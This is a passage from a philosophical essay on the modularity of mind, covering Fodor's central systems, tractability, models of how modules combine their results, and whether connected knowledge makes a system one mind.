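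This example is a problem for Carruthers's argument on either reading of "wide-scope encapsulation". If the term means that some information is permanently out of reach, the database is not wide-scope encapsulated but is still fast, so the third step is false. If it means only that the system can't take in everything on one occasion, the database is wide-scope encapsulated and the third step may be true, but the argument then gives no reason to expect barriers between the parts of a mind. The encyclopedia also objects to the move from the fourth step to the fifth, because even if every module is wide-scope encapsulated, other things could be too.

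A defender of modules can still object that an index doesn't guarantee tractability. A common term might lead to 200,000 records instead of 20, while a module with a small store of its own at least has a fixed limit on how much it can read. Rich and colleagues argue, however, that massive modularity loses its guarantee of tractability if it gives up encapsulation.

But a small store doesn't guarantee speed. A module with no access to the rest of the mind would still run for longer than the age of the universe if it used a truth table to check just 150 independent statements. Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, makes a related argument about perception, the best case for encapsulation. A visual system has to reconstruct a scene from poor data within milliseconds. Brooke-Wilson argues that this takes so much computation that consulting stored beliefs may add little to it,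 so sealing vision off from those beliefs would not explain its speed. The encyclopedia summarises his position as the claim that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability.

So limits on computation rule out a mind that checks every combination of its beliefs whenever it learns something. They still allow a mind in which everything known can bear on each belief, which is all the holism test requires.

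### Choosing where to look

An index makes stored information easy to retrieve, but a system still needs the right query to find what is relevant. The woman who heard about the burst pipe at the nursery had no reason to look under "budget". She could have reached the budget in two steps, from the nursery to her colleague's daughter and from the colleague to the deciding vote.

Following leads in this way requires reading few records at first. If each record leads to 20 others, a search three steps deep reads 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 records, which is less than one percent of a million. The fifth step alone would add 3.2 million, more than the database contains. A thinker who searches further than a few steps therefore has to drop most leads before finding out where they go.

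An index also depends on how someone filed the records. A naturalist who had filed Malthus's essay under "England" and "poverty" would not have found it by looking up "finches". No subject catalogue would have listed the pattern Darwin recognised in both. A thinker may be able to make such a connection for years before anything prompts it.

Cherniak thought that human memory must be organised for searching, with files inside larger files, so that a person can look through a small part of it and usually find what they need. Hume had found this ability almost magical. Cherniak explained it as the result of evolution favouring memories that keep related things together.

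Knowledge can also guide a narrow process from outside. McClamrock describes a picture that looks like random blotches to most people until someone tells them that it shows a Dalmatian sniffing the ground. They then see the dog clearly enough to say which paw is farthest forward. McClamrock suggests that the remark gives the visual system a hypothesis to test, much as seeing the word "nurse" helps people recognise "doctor" more quickly. Other parts of the mind would search the viewer's beliefs about dogs and pass on one suggestion, so the visual system would not have to search them itself. If thinking worked this way, any fact could influence a narrow process by affecting which suggestion it received. McClamrock claims only that holism about evidence leaves this possibility open, not that the mind is built like this.

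### Approximating a judgment about everything

A search that stops early needs rules about where to look and when to stop. Heuristics are rules that usually give a good enough answer with little work, and they can approximate even a Quinean judgment. Suppose a thinker has 1,000 beliefs, of which one theory would overturn 30 and its rival would overturn 70 others. A random sample of 100 beliefs will contain about three of the first group and seven of the second. Samples vary, but a thinker who checks only those 100 will rank the two theories correctly nearly nine times in ten.

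But people don't recall their beliefs at random. An astronomer asked about the age of the Sun is likely to think of astronomy first. In the example of Kelvin's Sun, a thinker who counted only the changes in astronomy preferred the wrong theory, and recalling more astronomy would not have helped.

Choosing a heuristic can be as hard as solving the original problem. A rule that works for choosing a restaurant may be disastrous for choosing a surgeon, so something has to match rules to situations. Some theorists propose another simple rule for this and credit evolution with supplying a good collection of rules. Defenders of massive modularity similarly credit evolution with supplying the right modules. Rich and colleagues prove that finding a suitable collection of heuristics or modules is itself intractable in the general case. With 40 candidate modules, there are more than a trillion possible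 collections. Evolution may have faced an easier version of the problem, so the proof doesn't show that such minds could not have evolved, but appealing to evolution leaves the main difficulty unexplained.

Stephens argues that people revise their beliefs using encapsulated modules and heuristics, which together come close to the holistic revision that philosophers have recommended. He accepts that such a system will make systematic errors, leaving some beliefs that no evidence can shift and some contradictions that a person can't remove. He argues that research on distorted memories and delusions confirms this.

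Many everyday errors fit his account, but they equally fit a mind with no internal barriers that searches badly. A reminder can help to tell the two apart. Suppose a man sets out on a Wednesday afternoon for a shop that he knows closes early on Wednesdays. If someone asks him what day it is, he will probably turn round, in which case he had access to the fact but had failed to look it up. If he agreed that it was Wednesday and that the shop closed early on Wednesdays, but kept walking in the belief that it was open, a poor search would no longer explain his mistake.

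## How a mind made only of modules could combine their results

Before she could worry about the budget, the woman who heard about the burst pipe had to know what a flood does to a building, who collects a small child when a nursery closes, and how a meeting decides by vote. A central system of the kind Fodor described could draw on all of this at once. If each kind of knowledge belongs to a separate module, though, one module's conclusion has to reach another. Defenders of massive modularity have proposed several ways this could happen. Whether these proposals leave the mind modular throughout depends on what "module" means.

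### Weaker senses of "module"

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers", including separate ones for recognising faces and catching cheats. Evolutionary psychologists seldom define a module in detail, so Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, pieced together a definition from their writings. A typical module solves one restricted class of problems. It is innate, evolved by natural selection and is found in all normally developing people, but it does not have to be encapsulated.

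Samuels also found that Cosmides and Tooby describe modules ambiguously, sometimes as separate minicomputers and sometimes as subroutines in one large program. Just as a laptop can run a word processor and Tetris on the same processor, a mind could run hundreds of subroutine modules on a single general-purpose machine. The image of the mind as a confederation fits separate minicomputers much better than it fits subroutines.

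The anthropologist Dan Sperber still holds that modules are encapsulated, but not that their operation is mandatory. In *Modularity and relevance* (2005), he imagines giving a lecture in London to about thirty people. He recognises several colleagues at a glance, but only near the end does he notice his Paris dentist in the second row. The dentist's face was in plain view the whole time, so the right input was not enough to make the recognition module finish processing it.

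Sperber cannot think of any part of the mind that uses everything a person knows as its database. He regards access to all that knowledge as a property of the whole mind. The holism test also applies to what the whole system can use, rather than what each part can use, so a mind built entirely from encapsulated modules could pass if their results reached enough of the other modules.

Carruthers's 2006 definition keeps only two of Fodor's nine marks of a module in full: damage can remove one module while sparing others, and the rest of the mind cannot inspect a module's workings. In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, Carruthers starts from the everyday sense in which a hi-fi is modular because its owner can have the tape deck without the CD player. In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, he explains that a module doesn't need a subject such as physics or biology.

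Barrett and Kurzban give the loosest definition of a module in *Modularity in Cognition*, where it is any mechanism with a specialised function. They distinguish the information a mechanism can access from the information it can process. A search engine, for example, can access the whole internet but does only one kind of thing with it. They even count the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B" as domain specific, since it works only on if-then statements.

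| Defenders | Marks they keep | Marks they drop as requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmides and Tooby | Domain specificity, innate development | Encapsulation |
| Sperber | Encapsulation | Mandatory operation, a fixed timetable of development |
| Carruthers (2006) | Separate breakdown, limited central accessibility; encapsulation only in the wide-scope sense | The rest |
| Barrett and Kurzban | Domain specificity, as a limit on the form of the input | Encapsulation, mandatory operation |

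One experiment that Barrett and Kurzban discuss shows how a part of the mind can be unaffected by something the whole person knows. Paul Rozin and colleagues offered people fudge in the shape of faeces. The participants knew it was only fudge, but they were more reluctant to eat it than people who were offered ordinary pieces. Barrett and Kurzban conclude that the system producing disgust does not take this kind of knowledge as input. As with the Müller-Lyer lines, the person's belief is still correct, so the case doesn't count against her on the holism test.

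### Arguments from design and from animals

Carruthers argues that complex living things evolve piece by piece, which is possible only if natural selection can alter one part without disturbing the others. He concludes that the mind, being complex and evolved, probably consists of such parts. The philosophers Woodward and Cowie object that selection often cannot alter parts separately. In their example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have two lungs because the body develops symmetrically, so changing the number would involve changes elsewhere. The sizes of the brain's areas also seem to be linked by how the brain grows.

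Another argument for massive modularity starts from animals. A desert ant returning with food works out the direction and distance to its nest by a method that would be useless for anything else. If animal minds consist of such specialized mechanisms, and human minds evolved from animal minds by small additions, then human minds probably consist of specialized mechanisms too. The encyclopedia reports two objections to Carruthers's case from Wilson (2008), *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*. The first is that the evidence from animals mainly shows domain specificity, which is not enough to make something a module by Carruthers's own definition. The second is that a long series of small additions can remove a feature that no single addition would remove.

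Cosmides and Tooby argue that specialized devices are more efficient than general ones, because a jack of all trades is "necessarily a master of none". Finding a mate, avoiding poisonous plants and escaping predators call for different solutions, and a device built for one of these can be fast and reliable because it makes no compromises.

Samuels replies that a specialised solution could be a specialised body of knowledge rather than a specialised mechanism. On what he calls the library model, one general reasoner consults many separate stores of information, some of them innate. Similarly, a restaurant could employ one cook with twenty recipe books instead of twenty cooks who each know one dish. The one cook would make soup and pastry differently by following different books. Cosmides and Tooby's criticism applies to a general reasoner that treats every problem alike, not to one that uses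 specialised knowledge for each problem.

The library model makes it much easier to explain how knowledge from different subjects comes together, because a single reasoner can consult two bodies of knowledge at once. It is compatible with modules for vision and language. It doesn't solve the relevance problem, since the reasoner still needs a way to choose which knowledge to consult. But it does show that specialised knowledge alone is not evidence for a group of specialised thinkers.

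### A patient who could not spot cheats

Brain damage might provide more direct evidence. If a single mechanism does all reasoning, an injury that impairs reasoning about one subject should also impair reasoning about others of the same difficulty. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) studied a man known as R.M., who injured his brain in a bicycle accident in 1974, at age 25.

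In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether anyone has broken a rule. Suppose the rule is "If you borrow my car, then you have to fill up the tank". Each of four cards describes one person, with one side showing whether they borrowed the car and the other whether they filled the tank. The visible sides read "borrowed the car", "did not borrow the car", "filled the tank" and "did not fill the tank". To find rule-breakers, a person has to turn over the first and last cards. When a rule merely describes something, such as which people have arthritis, only 5 to 30 percent of people choose the right cards. When the rule is a social contract, in which someone must meet a requirement in exchange for a benefit, 65 to 80 percent do.

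People do just as well with precaution rules, such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask". The researchers matched the two kinds of problem for length, logic and difficulty. They tested 37 people without brain damage and two patients, R.B. and B.G., whose extensive brain damage partly overlapped with R.M.'s.

| Percentage correct | Precaution rules | Social contracts | Difference |
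|---|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70.0 | 38.9 | 31.1 |
| R.B. | 85.0 | 83.0 | 2.0 |
| B.G. | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| People without brain damage (mean) | 71.0 | 69.8 | 1.2 |

R.M. solved 7 of the 18 social contract problems but did about as well as other people on the precaution problems. The gap between his two scores was about 2.6 standard deviations larger than the average gap among uninjured people. The problems he failed were not the ones other people found hardest. His family said that in daily life, too, he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

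Prinz objected, according to the encyclopedia, that deficits in reasoning about social exchange don't occur alone. R.M.'s results support this. Stone and colleagues had chosen him partly because he had trouble understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. When asked which words had to do with the mind, he agreed with the usual answers 82 percent of the time, while the comparison patients scored 96 and 97. With words for the body he scored 100. Because a social contract, unlike a precaution, involves an agreement with another person, a broader loss of social understanding might have lowered his score on social contracts but not on precautions. That would still suggest a specialised system, but one much larger than a cheat detector.

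The researchers wrote that a patient with the opposite pattern, poor with precautions but good with contracts, would make the case much stronger. The psychopathic prisoners in *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning* didn't show this pattern, because they did worse than other prisoners on both kinds of rule.

Even a clean separation would not rule out the library model. Samuels suggests that different regions of the brain might store different kinds of information for one general reasoner to use. An injury could then destroy what a person knows about contracts without damaging any specialised mechanism for reasoning about them.

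Other evidence about high-level thinking has similar problems. In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers cites autism as a selective difficulty with understanding minds, but according to the encyclopedia, such difficulties occur alongside differences in sensory processing and in the control of thought and action. People who do well at one kind of high-level thinking also tend to do well at others. A general mechanism would explain this, but good health or schooling could also improve many modules at once.

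### A common pool without a sorter

Fodor argued in 2000 that even a mind made of specialised modules would need something more general. If one module deals with triangles and another with squares, something has to tell triangles from squares before either can start. Whatever does so must take in both shapes, which makes it less specialised than the modules it serves. Adding another module to do the sorting only raises the question of what sorts that module's input.

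Clark Barrett replied in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005) that this objection assumes results travel through fixed pipes. Enzymes in a cell float among thousands of kinds of molecule, with no pipes or sorter, and each acts only on molecules that fit its binding site. It then releases the product into the same fluid, where another enzyme may take it up. Barrett proposed that modules could work this way, with each result going into a common pool. Barrett and Kurzban point out that light and sound both reach the eyes and the ears, and no device is needed to send the light to the eyes.

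A pool could deal with the burst pipe in four steps:

1. The language system posts "a burst pipe has closed the nursery".
2. A module for family matters takes in reports about places that care for children. It finds in its store that the colleague's daughter goes there, and posts "the colleague must fetch her daughter".
3. A module that keeps track of where people are takes this in and posts "the colleague may miss the meeting".
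4. A module for alliances has stored that the colleague holds the deciding vote, and posts "the budget may not pass".

Each module in this example uses only its input and its own stored information, and none has information about both plumbing and votes, but the final belief still depends on the pipe.

The matching can take many comparisons, however. If the pool holds 100 items, a module that needs one item makes at most 100 comparisons. A module that needs two items together may have to try 4,950 pairs, and one that needs three may have to try 161,700 combinations. Having modules work at the same time helps, unless the pool is very large. A million beliefs would form about 500 billion pairs. The pool can therefore hold only a small part of what a person knows, and something has to determine which part.

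A mind made only of modules may also miss a connection because no module accepts the relevant information as input, as might have happened with Malthus's essay and Darwin's biology. Barrett's model, which compares modules to enzymes, suggests a possible remedy. Enzymes can attach chemical tags that change how other enzymes treat a molecule, and modules could tag information in a similar way. If some other module had tagged "people" as "animals", a biology module could have accepted the essay. But that other module would then have had to make the key connection between people and animals.

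Barrett and Kurzban hold that this arrangement needs no general mechanism, and it is hard to call the pool itself a thinker, since it draws no conclusions. A defender of Fodor can answer that the pool and modules together do exactly what a central system does, because a fact about any subject may affect a belief about any other. A module for analogy that could compare any two items with the same structure, on any subject, would have covered Darwin's case. Barrett and Kurzban could count it as a module because it accepts only items of a certain form, while Fodor would probably have called it central.

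### Language as the joiner

Modules that share a pool must also share a format. Otherwise, the module for alliances could not use an item from the module for family matters. Natural language is an obvious candidate for this format because grammar does not restrict which topics can appear in the same sentence. "The nursery has flooded" and "she has the deciding vote" may come from separate modules, but a speaker can say "The nursery has flooded, so we may lose her vote".

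The psychologists Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke, who studied how people orient themselves, suggested in the 1990s that language combines information from different modules, and Carruthers developed the idea. On his account, the language module combines the outputs of the other modules. It can also generate new combinations in imagination, so a person can consider a thought even if no module handles its particular mix of subjects.

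Combining knowledge from different subjects does not always seem to require language. Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds an agent jumping to reach an object, with part of its path hidden. People who see this infer that the hidden part contains a barrier, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to jump. That inference uses knowledge about solid objects and about purposes, and children of that age are only beginning to produce single words. Carruthers could reply that a direct link evolved between those two modules and that people need language for less predictable combinations. However, each such link would reduce the number of combinations that require language.

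A mind can also form a sentence without believing it. Grammar allows both "The flood will sink the budget" and "The flood will save the budget", and a language module that used only a grammar and a vocabulary could not choose between them. So if language is to explain belief fixation, something else has to test the sentences the language module forms.

Carruthers has described a very simple module that could make some use of the other modules' results. It starts with what the person wants most and searches for a belief about what would bring that about. If she can do that thing here and now, she does it. If not, the module searches for a belief about what would bring that thing about. If it hasn't found something she can do after a fixed number of steps, it moves on to the next desire.

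Suppose the woman wants the budget to pass. The module finds her belief that the budget will pass if her colleague votes. She cannot make her colleague vote, so the module searches again and finds the belief that the colleague could stay if someone else fetched the child. A third search finds the belief that the child's grandfather would fetch the child if anyone rang him. The woman can ring him, so she picks up the telephone.

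This module can take in a belief about any subject, but it can use that belief in only one way. Its main weakness on the holism test is that it can take only a limited number of steps. If the limit were two, the woman would not have thought of the grandfather, even though she had every belief she needed.

Carruthers accepts that people are far more versatile. They can reason with "and", "or", "all" and "some", and there seems to be no particular limit on the kinds of reasoning they can use to decide what to do. He writes that this makes human practical reasoning look like just the sort of holistic central system that Fodor had in mind.

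*Moderately massive modularity* proposes a compromise. People consciously form beliefs and make decisions in a central arena that is not itself a module but is made up of modules, and the language module combines the outputs of the others. Whether this vindicates Fodor depends on whether he needed the central system to be separate machinery. His argument from belief fixation gave no reason to think he did, as the earlier example of a network with only local connections showed.

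### A stage that every module can see

If a pool can hold only some of what a person knows, one way to keep it manageable is to make it very small and its contents available to every module. The global workspace, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness, works this way. Many specialised processes run at the same time, outside the person's awareness. They compete to place their results in the workspace, which holds one item or a few and broadcasts them to all the processes. In Barrett's pool, by contrast, an item waits until some module takes it up.

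Broadcasting suits isotropy well, because it would let a fact about plumbing reach the module for alliances even if nobody had foreseen the connection. It is less obvious how broadcasting could support judgments about a whole belief system. To compare the two theories of the Sun's age, the mind would have to broadcast the consequences of a young Sun for geology and biology a few at a time, and some module would have to keep a running tally. The tally would be wrong if some consequences were never broadcast.

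What reaches the stage therefore matters a great deal. Sperber has a theory of how a modular mind could make this choice, though he writes about the brain's energy supply rather than a stage. Human modules have more potential input at any moment than they can process. In one experiment, about half the people monitoring a basketball game on a screen did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Sperber argues that modules compete for energy and that the brain tends to direct it where the input is most relevant.

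He defines relevance by what information adds when a thinker combines it with what is already in mind. Suppose someone believes that if the nursery closes, the colleague will go home, and that if she goes home, the vote will fail. The news that the nursery has closed is relevant because, combined with those beliefs, it yields two conclusions that neither the news nor the beliefs yield alone. The news that it is raining adds no such conclusions. Other things being equal, information is more relevant the more it changes what the person believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process.

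If the brain had to calculate all this, the calculation might take more effort than it saved, so Sperber suggests that the brain follows physical signs instead. A build-up of lactate in a muscle, for example, is a sign that the muscle cannot keep up the same effort for long, and no calculation is needed to produce it. Patterns of brain activity might similarly show that one line of thought is producing more for less effort than another, and energy would flow towards it. Sperber allows that some devices may help to manage this, but he thinks competition among modules is likely to work better than a central controller, just as markets work better than central planning.

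The scheme has a drawback that follows from his own account. A module that is already active takes fewer resources to keep running, so input that bears on the current subject has an advantage over other input. This will often be useful, but it would strengthen the astronomer's tendency to think mainly of astronomy when judging the Sun's age.

A workspace resembles Fodor's central system because information from every subject passes through it and becomes available throughout the mind. Defenders of modules can say that the workspace only holds and distributes information, while the modules do the thinking. Whether they are right may depend on how content enters the workspace. If content is selected by local signs of activity, as Sperber suggests, no part of the mind has to survey what the whole mind knows. If some process first judges which content matters most to everything else the person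 believes, that process is doing the work of Fodor's central system.

### Specialised languages that call on one another

Most of these proposals describe in words or diagrams how modules' results are combined, so it is hard to tell what they leave out. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (September 2026), Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues present one that runs on a computer. They suggest that each body of specialised understanding, such as the understanding of other minds or of physical objects, resembles a small programming language made for one purpose.

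SQL, a language for searching databases, is a familiar example. It can find the ten cheapest two-bedroom flats near a station, although SQL itself contains nothing about flats or stations. It provides fast methods for sorting and filtering information that the programmer supplies. Chandra and colleagues use a language called memo in the same way to reason about people. Its basic terms include "knows", "wants" and "chooses", and it has built-in methods for working out what someone probably wants from what they do. It contains no facts about any particular person or place. They present memo as a working case of Carruthers's wide-scope encapsulation, because a program in memo can receive any small part of the larger system's knowledge but never all of it.

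They also show how two such languages can work together, using Csibra's jumping agent. A program in memo represents an observer who doesn't know whether there is a wall, and computes what the agent would do in each case. To score a movement, it calls a physics program, which simulates the movement and reports whether the agent reached the object. The score is one point for success, minus the effort the movement took. Walking scores well if the path is clear and badly if there is a wall.

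With invented figures, suppose the agent would jump with probability 0.95 if there were a wall and 0.2 if there were not, and the observer starts out thinking that a wall is as likely as not. After seeing the jump, the observer should think that there is a wall with probability

P(wall | jump) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.475 / 0.575 ≈ 0.83

The physics program has no information about wants or beliefs, and memo has none about gravity. Separate teams wrote them and never spoke to each other. The physics program only has to give memo a score for each movement, so two specialized systems can produce a joint conclusion while exchanging very little information.

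In this example the researchers themselves decided that the physics mattered and wrote the code that connected the two programs. They then built a prototype in which a language model, DeepSeek v4, makes such decisions. In one of their test problems, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit a friend at a University of California campus. He looks up which campus it is and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks his friend studies at Irvine.

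The language model listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and scored each combination. Flying scored 5 for Berkeley, which is far away, and −2 for Irvine, which is an easy drive. The model then wrote a program in memo that calculated that Travis probably did not think his friend was at Irvine. When the researchers asked whether it is quicker to drive from Boston to Dartmouth or to Yale, the model wrote ordinary code instead of using memo, because the question wasn't about anyone's state of mind.

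Chandra and colleagues compare this with a recent hypothesis that the brain's language system extracts information from what people hear or read and passes it to more specialised regions. Brain scans fit the hypothesis. Regions that deal with other minds respond strongly to stories about what people think but not to similar stories about physical things, while the language regions respond equally to both.

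The prototype reasons about minds in a specialised part, which can still use knowledge about airports. But the part that chooses this knowledge is about as general as a machine could be. It answers questions on every subject, selects which specialised part to use and supplies the facts. Someone who agrees with Fodor could say that the researchers have built a modular mind by adding a central system to control it.

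As the researchers point out, memo, not the language model, makes the crucial inference about what Travis probably believes. But the language model's scores largely determine the result. Suppose the system also had the information that Travis had lost his driving licence, and the language model failed to take it into account. Memo would still calculate correctly from the scores it received, but it could not detect that one of them was wrong.

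## Whether using all one's knowledge makes a system one mind

Knowing how information travels through a system is not enough to establish how many minds it contains without a further argument. In the prototype that reasoned about Travis, a language model chose the facts and a specialised program did the calculation. An engineer could list every number that passed between them and still not know whether to call the pair one reasoner or two.

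Philosophers have often taken it as obvious that each person is one mind, and drawn conclusions from this about what a mind or a brain could be made of.

### Descartes, Gall and Flourens

In *Meditation VI* (1641), René Descartes argued that the mind, unlike the body, has no parts. When he considered himself simply as a thinking thing, he found something "quite single and complete". He held that losing a foot takes nothing away from the mind, and that the abilities to will, understand and perceive are not parts of it, because the same mind does all three. The philosopher Noa Naaman-Zauderer explains that this was one of his two main arguments for the distinction between mind and body. It also broke with Plato and Aristotle, who had divided the soul into rational and irrational parts.

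Descartes looked inward and found no parts, but introspection is the weak point of his argument. If introspection can't reveal how most modules work, as it can't for the language system, a mind could have hundreds of them and still seem single from the inside. Barrett and Kurzban think most psychologists today would probably accept that the mind has at least some internal structure.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists both Descartes and Franz Joseph Gall as advocates of mental faculties, but they meant different things by "faculties". Descartes meant abilities of one mind, whereas Gall thought each faculty had its own organ in the brain, with its own memory and judgment.

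Gall's main argument was that people's abilities are uneven. He reasoned that if everyone had a single memory, someone who easily remembered tunes should remember geometry just as easily. Fodor admired Gall but thought this a fallacy, since one faculty can be strong in one use and weak in another. Top chess players, for example, remember chess positions better than they remember other things. But they lose this advantage when the arrangement of the pieces makes no sense, so they seem to be remembering what they understand rather than using a separate memory for chess. Uneven abilities are therefore poor evidence that a person contains several thinkers.

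The French physiologist Pierre Flourens attacked Gall in *Phrenology examined*, which he dedicated to the memory of Descartes. According to Fodor, Flourens inferred from the unity of the self that the brain has no specialised parts. Flourens did complain that Gall ignored "the unity of the me", which he considered a plain fact of consciousness. But he also relied on experiments, and he accepted that some parts of the brain are specialised. He found that an animal without its cerebellum lost only its control of movement, and that one without a certain midbrain structure lost only its sight. He denied divisions only within the cerebral hemispheres, where he located intelligence.

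Flourens removed birds' cerebral hemispheres slice by slice. W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* describes how the birds gradually lost the use of all their senses and their capacity for voluntary action as he removed more of the cortex, seemingly regardless of whether he cut from the front, the back or the side. Flourens concluded from this that every mental faculty resides in the same place, and that the understanding is therefore a unit.

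A decline in all abilities at once shows that they depend on something in common, but not that they share information. If the power supply to an office weakens, every lamp dims and every clerk works more slowly, even if the clerks have never communicated.

Later research also went against his account of the hemispheres. Psychoanalysis and Psychotherapy reports that investigators who refined his techniques and combined them with others eventually established that parts of the cortex have specific functions. These functions concerned sensation and movement, so they didn't support Gall's account either. People still counted as single minds after this discovery, so a lack of specialised parts in the hemispheres can't be what makes a person one mind.

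Flourens raised a better objection when he asked where the general intelligence was among so many little understandings. Gall had defined reason as the result of all the intellectual faculties acting at the same time. Flourens replied that reason is a power in its own right and not a result of anything. *Faculties and Modularity* suggests that Gall assumed, without argument, that his largely independent faculties together made up an intelligent system. He never explained what the faculties had to do for one another to produce a single reasoner, and the holism test is one way to fill that gap.

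### Why shared knowledge might make one mind

A good argument for the test comes from a case that Flourens quotes from Descartes. A stick partly in water looks bent but feels straight. Descartes argued that reason has to decide which sense to trust, because sight and touch only give different reports. He was disagreeing with people who said that touch corrects the error of sight.

Whatever makes that decision must have both reports. If an expert on sight concluded that the stick was bent, an expert on touch concluded that it was straight, and neither passed its conclusion on, they would disagree, but nobody would be puzzled. A conflict between two pieces of information becomes a problem to solve only when something has both of them. The same is true of the woman who knows about both the closed bridge and her brother's drive, and it is why the two silent clerks seem to be two minds.

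Another argument starts from what a belief is. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, reports Fodor's view that a state is a belief because of how it connects to perception, behaviour and the person's other mental states. A note in a drawer that reads "the bridge closes on Friday" is not a belief, but the same information in the woman's head is, partly because it can combine with her other beliefs and change what she does. If connections make something a belief, they might also settle whose belief it is. The clerk who read the notice believes that the bridge will close and the clerk with the diary does not, because the information is connected only to the first clerk's plans and memories.

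Fodor did not take that extra step. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who argued with him for decades, might have had more reason to. Fodor thought that connections to other states help to make something a belief but hardly affect what it is about. Dennett thought that what a belief is about also depends on its function. On his view, a stored sentence that nothing could ever use would not be about a bridge.

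Both versions of the argument, though, support only the claim that a belief needs some connections within a mind, not the holism test's stronger requirement that it be connected to everything. A belief about a bridge can have the right connections to beliefs about roads and journeys without being able to affect anything the person thinks about music. If indirect connections were enough, they would join far too much. The people in a village may all be connected through neighbours who talk to each other, but the village is not one mind.

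Action provides another reason to expect unity. A person has one body and cannot go both left and right, so if some modules signal left and others right, something has to resolve the conflict. A simple rule, such as letting the strongest signal win, could do this without a central system that knows everything the modules know. Like traffic lights coordinating separate drivers, such a rule would not by itself make the modules one mind.

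People also treat inconsistencies within one person's beliefs differently from inconsistencies between two people's beliefs. Suppose the woman discovers that she believes the bridge is closed, that her brother must cross it, and that he will be on time. She has made a mistake and ought to correct it. If her neighbour holds one of these beliefs and she holds the other two, she can argue with him or let the disagreement stand. Being one mind may partly consist in having to resolve conflicts among one's own beliefs.

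I find this the most persuasive of the arguments.

However, it supports a claim about how a mind should reason more than a claim about how it does reason. The woman ought to reconcile her three beliefs even if she never manages to. A person who rarely connected what she knew might therefore still be one mind, but one that reasoned badly, and a low result on the holism test would measure how badly she reasoned.

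### Unity without a central system

Cosmides and Tooby called the mind a confederation, which suggests separate states joined by a treaty. Pinker, who also believes in specialised mental systems, compares them to the organs of a body, which suggests a single thing. Yet the two metaphors describe much the same architecture.

Shared fate may be enough to make a body one organism, but it doesn't give that organism one set of connected beliefs. The body's organs share a blood supply and live or die together, even though the liver has no access to most of what the eyes pick up. Modules also share a body and its fate, and perhaps a mind needs no more unity than that. But a pilot and a co-pilot share the fate of one aeroplane and are still two people.

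Pinker's comparison of mental modules to organs is more useful for explaining how modules might overlap. Many organs contain the same kinds of tissue, whereas chips on a circuit board are separate parts connected by a few tracks. Similarly, he argues, one specialised kind of thought can be an ingredient of another. The concept of an artefact, for example, combines the concept of an object, from intuitive physics, with that of a goal, from intuitive psychology. If modules overlap like this, we can't count minds by counting modules.

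Dennett complains that Fodor was trying to rescue Descartes. "Granny" in Dennett's title stands for common sense, and he accuses Fodor of presenting common-sense beliefs about the mind as science. He objects mainly to Fodor's insistence that beliefs are real inner states with definite contents, but also to Fodor's pessimism about studying the central systems. A thinking part that nobody can study piece by piece does look rather like Descartes's undivided mind.

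The holism test can survive this criticism because it doesn't require a central part. The network that interprets a Necker cube, for example, has none. Someone could reject Fodor's central systems and still think that a system is one mind to the degree that its knowledge is connected.

### Science and other pools of knowledge

Fodor modelled belief fixation on science, which is the work of many minds. This is a problem for the view that holism is enough to make a system one mind.

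Pinker gives an example of how a scientific belief can bear on a seemingly unrelated one. A definition of art might depend on whether every human culture has art, which might depend on how early in prehistory people began to make it, which might depend on the radiocarbon dating of cave paintings. So a change in what physicists believe about radioactive decay could alter the definition of art. A physicist, an archaeologist, an anthropologist and a philosopher could each supply one link without understanding the other links. If a system is one mind whenever any fact can bear on any of its beliefs, then these four people and their colleagues are one mind, which few would accept.

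A defender of the test can point out that real science does poorly on it, because a result in a journal changes nobody's beliefs until somebody reads it, and many relevant results go unread for years. This is true, but it makes the verdict depend on how well results reach scientists. If a perfect librarian immediately brought each scientist every relevant fact, science would pass the test, yet it would still seem to consist of thousands of better-informed scientists.

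Science doesn't form one belief on each question. When Miyake's team thought the Sun was an unlikely source of the carbon-14 spike and Usoskin's team argued that it was the source, there was no further belief that belonged to science. Two researchers with the same information can still reach different conclusions, for instance because one cares more about simplicity. A stricter test could require a system to settle on one answer to each question. Some groups would pass, since a committee can adopt a single judgment through the kind of formal procedure that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied. The members would still keep their own opinions.

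A defender could also accept the conclusion and call science one mind in a limited sense, with connected beliefs and no consciousness. That is consistent, but it ignores aims. Imagine two chess players whose brains are linked so that each knows everything the other knows, including the other's plans. Any fact either of them has can now bear on any belief either of them forms. But one is still trying to win with White and the other with Black, and each chooses only their own moves, so the game is still between two players.

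This seems to refute the claim that connected knowledge is sufficient for being one mind. Adding a requirement about aims would deal with the chess players, but it would have to be worded carefully, because a single person can also have conflicting aims. A man who wants both to lose weight and to eat the cake still makes one choice about the cake. The chess players make separate choices throughout, which is a better reason to count them as two minds than the conflict between their aims.

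Very small systems raise a different problem. The language system that Fodor described can use its whole stored grammar and vocabulary on any sentence. Considered alone, it can consult everything it stores, so a completely sealed module would pass the test perfectly. The natural reply is that the test applies only to systems with beliefs, and a device that analyses syntax has none. This is reasonable, but it means that the test needs an account of belief as well as connected knowledge.

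### An animal with few links between its abilities

Gall liked to compare human aptitudes with the instincts of animals. As Fodor explains the comparison, a bird may have one mechanism for building nests and another for singing, and it doesn't do either by applying a general intelligence.

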